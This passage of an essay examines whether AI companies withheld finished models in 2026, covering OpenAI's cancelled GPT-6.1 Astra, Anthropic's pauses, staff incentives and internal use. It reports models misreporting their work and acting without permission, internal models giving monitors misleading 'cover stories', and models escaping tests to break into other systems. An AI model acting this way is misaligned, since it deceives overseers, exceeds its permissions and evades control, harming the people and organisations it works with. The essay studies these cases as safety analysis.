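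During the same eleven days, on 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* it had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it would go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe.

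OpenAI did not promise to release the model once it had fixed these faults. It said it would focus on making later models safer, and by December it was selling one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra. It therefore gave up a launch and perhaps a few weeks of extra sales, while customers could keep using the original Astra.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several academics welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford added that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not remove the underlying problem. OpenAI's later models should therefore face new tests as well as the ones GPT-6.1 failed.

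Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison also suggests why this cancellation was easier than most. An agent that misreports its own work is a worse product, and customers who had to check everything GPT-6.1 told them might not have wanted it for long.

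### Anthropic's three measures in November

In September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he described what Anthropic had done about it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, runs several of these steps together, as if the company had postponed the release of its newest model by six weeks. Amodei had described three separate decisions:

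- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. This pushed back some launches, and he gave no date for the pause to end.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model, which he did not name, while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It postponed the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, gives the change as from November to January.

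The six weeks refer only to the training delay. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to gain time to protect the next model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

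He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up half its lead. But nobody had trained that model yet, so the pause in general release is better evidence of restraint with finished work. The setback from that pause is hard to estimate because Amodei did not say how many launches had slipped or by how long.

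Anthropic also introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow. He also said Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards. Anthropic probably gives up more by moving those people than by waiting two weeks.

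A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Its promise to delay still applies only if it is well ahead or all its close competitors are careful, and Amodei's remark about companies being a few months apart makes it doubtful that Anthropic is far enough ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the measures as "voluntary and unilateral". So, as with Mythos Preview, Anthropic held back without saying a promise required it to.

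Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, doubts that the company's record proves as much as Amodei thinks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but adds that at other times it does not, and sometimes it has no real choice. The June shutdown is an obvious example of Anthropic having no real choice, so the company deserves no credit for restraint even though its models were off the market for a time.

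### The cryptographic methods

On 5 December the two companies announced, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that while testing unreleased models each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms, and they are keeping their methods secret.

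The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027. American officials had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The agency is part of GCHQ, which once kept one of its own cryptographic discoveries secret for more than twenty years.

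Here the finished work is knowledge that someone could publish, not a product, and withholding it costs the companies little income. The researchers lose some credit, at least for now. The companies also have an obvious point at which they could publish safely, because the methods will be much less dangerous once most organisations have switched to the newer standards. (Messages that someone recorded before the switch might still be at risk.)

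Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third may too. Keeping the methods secret gives other people time to replace the old algorithms, but it cannot keep the weaknesses hidden for good. If a customer could get a similar result by asking a model the right questions, Anthropic and OpenAI would also have to restrict that model or block those questions.

### Whether any model has stayed on the shelf

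Leaving aside the pauses in training and the limits on staff use, there were four decisions in 2026 to keep finished models from customers.

| What the company withheld | From whom | Condition for release | How long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models (Anthropic) | Everyone except staff and selected partners | Stronger safeguards against hacking | About three and a half months from first wide staff use | General release of Fable 5 |
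| Astra (OpenAI) | All customers | Safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm | 27 days from the first public warning | Release in stages |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | All customers | The company's own safety bar | No planned end | Cancelled in favour of later models |
| New frontier models (Anthropic) | General customers | Better misuse classifiers | No end date announced | In force on 30 November |

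GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model that a company has apparently withheld for good on safety grounds. OpenAI had finished it and planned its launch before dropping it, but it behaved worse than the model already on sale. None of these decisions permanently withheld a model because it worked too well. The bomb's builders in Chicago were considering that kind of decision when some of them voted to keep the weapon out of the war. There could be other cases the companies have never disclosed.

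People who think the promises are working can fairly object that permanent refusal is the wrong standard. The companies promised to wait until a model was safe enough, and such a promise should lead to a wait that ends in better safeguards. The biologists at Asilomar did much the same when they let most experiments resume under containment rules, and few people think they broke their word by going back to work. Astra's refusal rate rose well above its predecessor's, and OpenAI stopped the work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 within weeks of the planned launch, when it could easily have decided that the faults were tolerable.

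The companies held back although rivals were close. According to a summary by ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI describes its pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. The day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind attributed its latest model's gains to AI that helps to improve itself, which probably made it harder for Anthropic to slow down.

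The opposing case is that neither company had to choose between its promise and its business for long in 2026. Two companies might both promise to withhold a dangerous model until they have adequate safeguards. One would wait as long as necessary. The other would wait four months, then release the model anyway and give some reason why its safeguards were now adequate. If the safeguards take a month to build, both companies release the model after a month. Someone who thought the two kinds of company equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards, because both would have behaved the same way.

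By this reasoning, the Mythos and Astra delays are weak evidence of what either company would do if safeguards took years. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 is slightly better evidence, but even an impatient company might have dropped an unreliable model when it had a good one on sale and another coming. A better test would need a model that customers badly wanted, no prospect of an adequate safeguard, and a competitor about to launch something similar. Some staff at both companies already doubt that their strongest internal models can be released safely, so such a test may come soon.

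Knowing the standard in advance would also help. OpenAI now proposes that AI companies agree on shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before going past each one, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. It has not yet set the threshold or decided how a company would pass the check. Astra would have failed in September if the rule had been that every new model must be at least as easy to monitor as the one before.

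## Whether AI researchers accept it, and whether internal use undoes it

Many employees of AI companies also want a way to set shared limits. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that once AI can automate AI research, it may improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they wanted slowing down to be possible later but did not ask anyone to do it yet. They also did not mention withholding finished models, so a researcher could sign and still expect her own model to go on sale soon.

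Employees risked little by signing the statement. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The physicists who signed Szilard's petition in 1945 risked much more. The share of staff who agreed with the statement is also hard to estimate, because Google alone employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom do not build AI models, and researchers who disagreed had no way to record their disagreement.

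The signers' comments are more informative than their number. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Both men wanted limits that would bind every company, which is only weak evidence that they would accept their own employer holding back alone.

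### People who left and people who stayed

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in early September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought competitive pressure outweighed the companies' safety work, though he did not call that work fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He left the industry, which makes his warning more convincing than if he had joined a rival.

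Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. But he also believed Anthropic was trying its best, so he did not endorse everything Coxon had said. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, added that employees worried more the more senior they were.

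Hubinger and Marks both wrote under their own names while working for Anthropic. Roy Woodruff didn't have that freedom at Livermore, so an Anthropic employee's silence probably means a little more than a weapons designer's did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong, though still inadequate. However, Hubinger and Marks were writing about how dangerous AI could become, and someone who shares their view can still want to sell the current model.

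Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left with a letter about a world "in peril", but Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found it too vague to show which decisions, if any, Sharma objected to.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) is much more specific. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built research infrastructure, and quit about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November. Zarkesh argues that people who expect Anthropic to do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify one safety compromise after another. They also have a reason to think badly of their competitors, because the more trustworthy OpenAI seems, the harder it is to justify racing it. Zarkesh recognised how extensive this motivated reasoning was only after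 leaving.

If that is right, paying staff well and giving them credit may not be enough. An engineer might happily give up a bonus but not the company's lead, because she thinks the world is safer if Anthropic has it. The Soviet biologist who believed that the Americans were cheating could reason similarly. But Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for delaying a training run and moving researchers to safety work, so staff with this outlook can evidently accept some costly delays.

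In late November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Mills had more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies.

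People who agree to talk to a reporter are a poor sample of the staff. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 researchers, 100 think its best model is too dangerous to release. If each of those 100 has a 20% chance of talking to a reporter and everyone else has a 1% chance, the reporter will hear from about 20 worried researchers and 9 others. More than two thirds of the sources would be worried, compared with a tenth of the staff. The Axios report is therefore good evidence that people at both companies are having this argument, but poor evidence of how many are on each side. Neither company denied the argument in the replies that Mills quotes.

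Most of the employees who spoke out in 2026 wanted more restraint than their employers did, whereas the creators of Google's chatbot had wanted less. This may be partly because staff who would resent losing a model permanently had little to protest about, as the companies released most of the models they held back or soon replaced them with better ones.

A survey can reach people who would never sign a letter or call a reporter. Nolan cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of AI. But these questions measured fear of AI in general, and the answers are four years old. An AI company could instead poll the people who trained a model before its leaders decide whether to release it, much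 as Farrington Daniels polled the Chicago scientists about the bomb.

### What a company can do with a model it withholds

When an AI company withholds a model but uses it internally, its staff still see it do useful work, unlike scientists whose drug is shelved, and the company gets some return on the cost of training. This should make withholding the model easier for the staff to accept and for the company to afford.

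Internal use can also be safer than release. Kwon and Casper note that the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, and that the company controls the environment. The company can also study the model before anyone else has it. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a program that imitates voices, in late 2022 and kept it inside the company until early 2024. *AI Behind Closed Doors* commends this caution because OpenAI used the early version for safety research and to develop safeguards.

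In the earlier example, releasing the finished product brings a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of *H*, so release is worth 100 − *H*. Suppose the company could instead use the product only internally, with a benefit of 60 and a fifth of the harm, so that internal use is worth 60 − 0.2*H*. The company does best to release the product if *H* is below 50, use it internally if *H* is between 50 and 300, and leave it unused only if *H* is above 300.

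Without internal use, the company would release the product if *H* was below 100 and leave it unused if *H* was above 100. Internal use therefore leads the company to withhold the product from customers at a lower *H*, but to stop using it altogether only at a much higher one. If *H* is 200, the company runs a product it would otherwise have shelved, and expects 40 of harm for a benefit of 60. If it has misjudged the danger and half the harm remains, the harm is 100.

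How much harm remains depends on what makes the model dangerous. Keeping it inside the company removes most of the people who might use it to break into computers, but may not help much if the danger is that the model will act against its makers' wishes. Kwon and Casper write that companies often run internal versions they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that companies have weaker commercial reasons to make an internal model safe, and may discover its faults only after staff have come to rely on it.

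"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from unreleased models. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Those people are the main safeguard when a model has no outside users.

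Internal use could also give one company a lot of power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which a company goes from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions by running copies of a model that can do their work. Its models could then improve so quickly that nobody caught up, and the public and the government might not notice until late. Selling access might seem a minor business compared with internal use, and it would help competitors automate their own research. Such a company would have good reason to withhold its best model even if it were safe to release, and an outsider could easily mistake this for restraint.

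Regulators would have trouble telling the difference too. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that it leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and that the state receives summaries rather than the test data behind them. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would allow enforcement only after a company released a system, so a company could avoid enforcement by using its most dangerous model only internally.

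Some of the people Mills spoke to would still prefer to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give outsiders products built for science, mathematics or business. This plan is reasonable if the main danger comes from customers, but bad if the companies cannot control the models. It would also leave a few executives to decide who benefits from them.

### Credit from unreleased models

Staff can already win public recognition for work done with a model that nobody outside the company can use. The clearest examples come from work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which states that certain zeros of a mathematical function all lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude proved in August that at least 67.2% of them do. Mathematicians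 had previously proved this for 41.6%.

Anthropic published a paper on this result that names Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Two staff mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

In November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis itself. He released no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Instead he published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the code and confirmed the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes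 the Lean community congratulating him.

None of the checkers needed access to the model, so Alpöge's claim, unlike GCHQ's, does not depend on his employer's records. Alpöge waited five days for public credit, compared with 24 years for Clifford Cocks.

Even those five days show that the company had some control. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge had messaged Amodei to ask about "my ability to announce", because Anthropic was about to list its shares. He announced the proof the day after the listing. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, quotes Alpöge as saying that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect". The delay was trivial, but a company could use the same power to hold back a result for years.

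The credit also goes mainly to the person who used the model. The engineers who trained it can point to the proof as evidence of what they built, but few mathematicians will learn their names. The user's share may shrink as models improve, because someone who types one good question will probably not get much credit for the answer. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt, according to an article that Torres summarises.

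Mathematics is an unusually convenient field for publishing results from an unreleased model, because a proof about prime numbers is rarely dangerous. A researcher who uses such a model to break a widely used cipher cannot safely publish the method, so she is in much the same position as Cocks. Even a harmless proof advertises the withheld model, and the more impressive the proof, the more customers will want the model.

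### Shares and the stock market listing

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI is preparing its own listing. An employee with shares gains when investors expect the company to make more money, so withholding a model that customers want could lower the value of her shares even if her salary stays the same.

Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of her company's shares, and its decision to withhold a model lowers their value by 3%, or $60,000. In *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis*, Lee (2026) reported around midday on 20 November that Anthropic's shares were down about 12%, which would have cost the engineer $240,000 in a morning. With ordinary swings that large, she may never know how much the company's caution cost her. The company's executives will find the loss harder to ignore, because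 shareholders will ask them about it.

Staff who own shares have a stake in the whole company rather than in one model. In this respect they are more like employees of a large drug company with many projects than founders of a small one with a single drug. But they can still profit from a withheld model if the company uses it internally to speed up research and the next model sells better as a result. They would lose more if the company stopped using the model internally too.

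Giving the money away does not remove the incentive. In a comment on the online post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, someone who appears to work at Anthropic describes a binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, the most their employer would match. They expected to donate most of the rest too, but had not yet been able to sell any. They would have little selfish reason to want a high share price, but a higher price would mean more money for the charities. Generosity can therefore also be a reason to favour release, much as Zarkesh describes altruism as a reason to favour a lead over rivals.

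Researchers' career choices can also reward restraint. In the November essay that Mowshowitz discusses, Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may cite a practice to seem a good fit, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. Still, researchers in great demand can penalize an employer for carelessness, which the physicists at Los Alamos could not do to the army.

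### Checking rivals and guarding models

Staff at different companies have sometimes tried to reassure one another. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter backing Anthropic, which was under pressure from the Department of War. Reece (2026), in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*, quotes their argument that dividing the companies would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". The letter addresses the problem the six companies faced in the earlier illustration, where each would hold back if it expected the others to, although employees cannot promise what their employers will do.

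OpenAI has gone further by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text after its first long stage of training. Companies usually guard these figures because they show how fast they are improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" and a possible basis for agreeing on a pace. But he warns that the measure is only a rough guide to danger, since later training and safeguards change what a model does. OpenAI may also prefer a measure that suits its competitive position.

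According to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, AI companies had discussed auditing one another by late September, and six had signed a White House accord by mid-October. Amodei evidently did not think the accord was enough, because at the end of November he was still calling for a law that would place outside evaluators in companies with employee-like access and set a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

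A company that withholds a model also has to contain it, because a model, unlike a botulinum sequence in a locked file, can get out by itself. In July, AI models got out of internal tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other companies' systems, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened security, but a company still has more to guard when thousands of employees and automated agents use a model than when it keeps the model on a disconnected computer.

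### The historical conditions at AI companies

The older cases suggest seven conditions that help builders accept that their work will go unused, or help keep it unused.

| Condition | Does it hold at frontier AI companies? | Evidence | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit without use | Partly | Mathematicians recognised Alpöge's proof within a day, though the model remained unreleased | Yoshua Bengio argued in 2015 that the strongest researchers avoid closed companies |
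| Pay not tied to release | Mostly not | Staff own shares, and Anthropic is now a listed company | Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission; Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed |
| A decider without a stake | Rarely | Company leaders normally decide, but the government restricted Fable 5 in June | Coxon thinks companies should not decide alone; Anthropic points to its trust and outside reviewers |
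| A condition set beforehand | Partly | OpenAI requires "sufficient" safeguards but judges them itself; Anthropic's promise to delay applies only in some competitive situations | Zarkesh thinks safety policies gave way to competition; Anthropic says pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| Rivals bound and checked | Mostly not | The July signatories said the world lacked the tools to pace AI; companies have since discussed auditing one another | Zarkesh sees OpenAI's disclosure as a real step towards cooperation |
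| Other work for the builders | Yes, for now | Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and both companies keep building new models | Some insiders who spoke to Mills want companies to stop training models, which would end much of this work |
| Secure custody | Not reliably | Unreleased models escaped from tests at both companies | OpenAI says it has since strengthened its containment |

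Of these, credit and other work are the easiest for a company to provide while its staff can still run the withheld model and train the next one. If a model were too dangerous even for its makers to use, they could no longer earn credit by using it. If the same danger also meant training had to stop, many would need a different kind of job.
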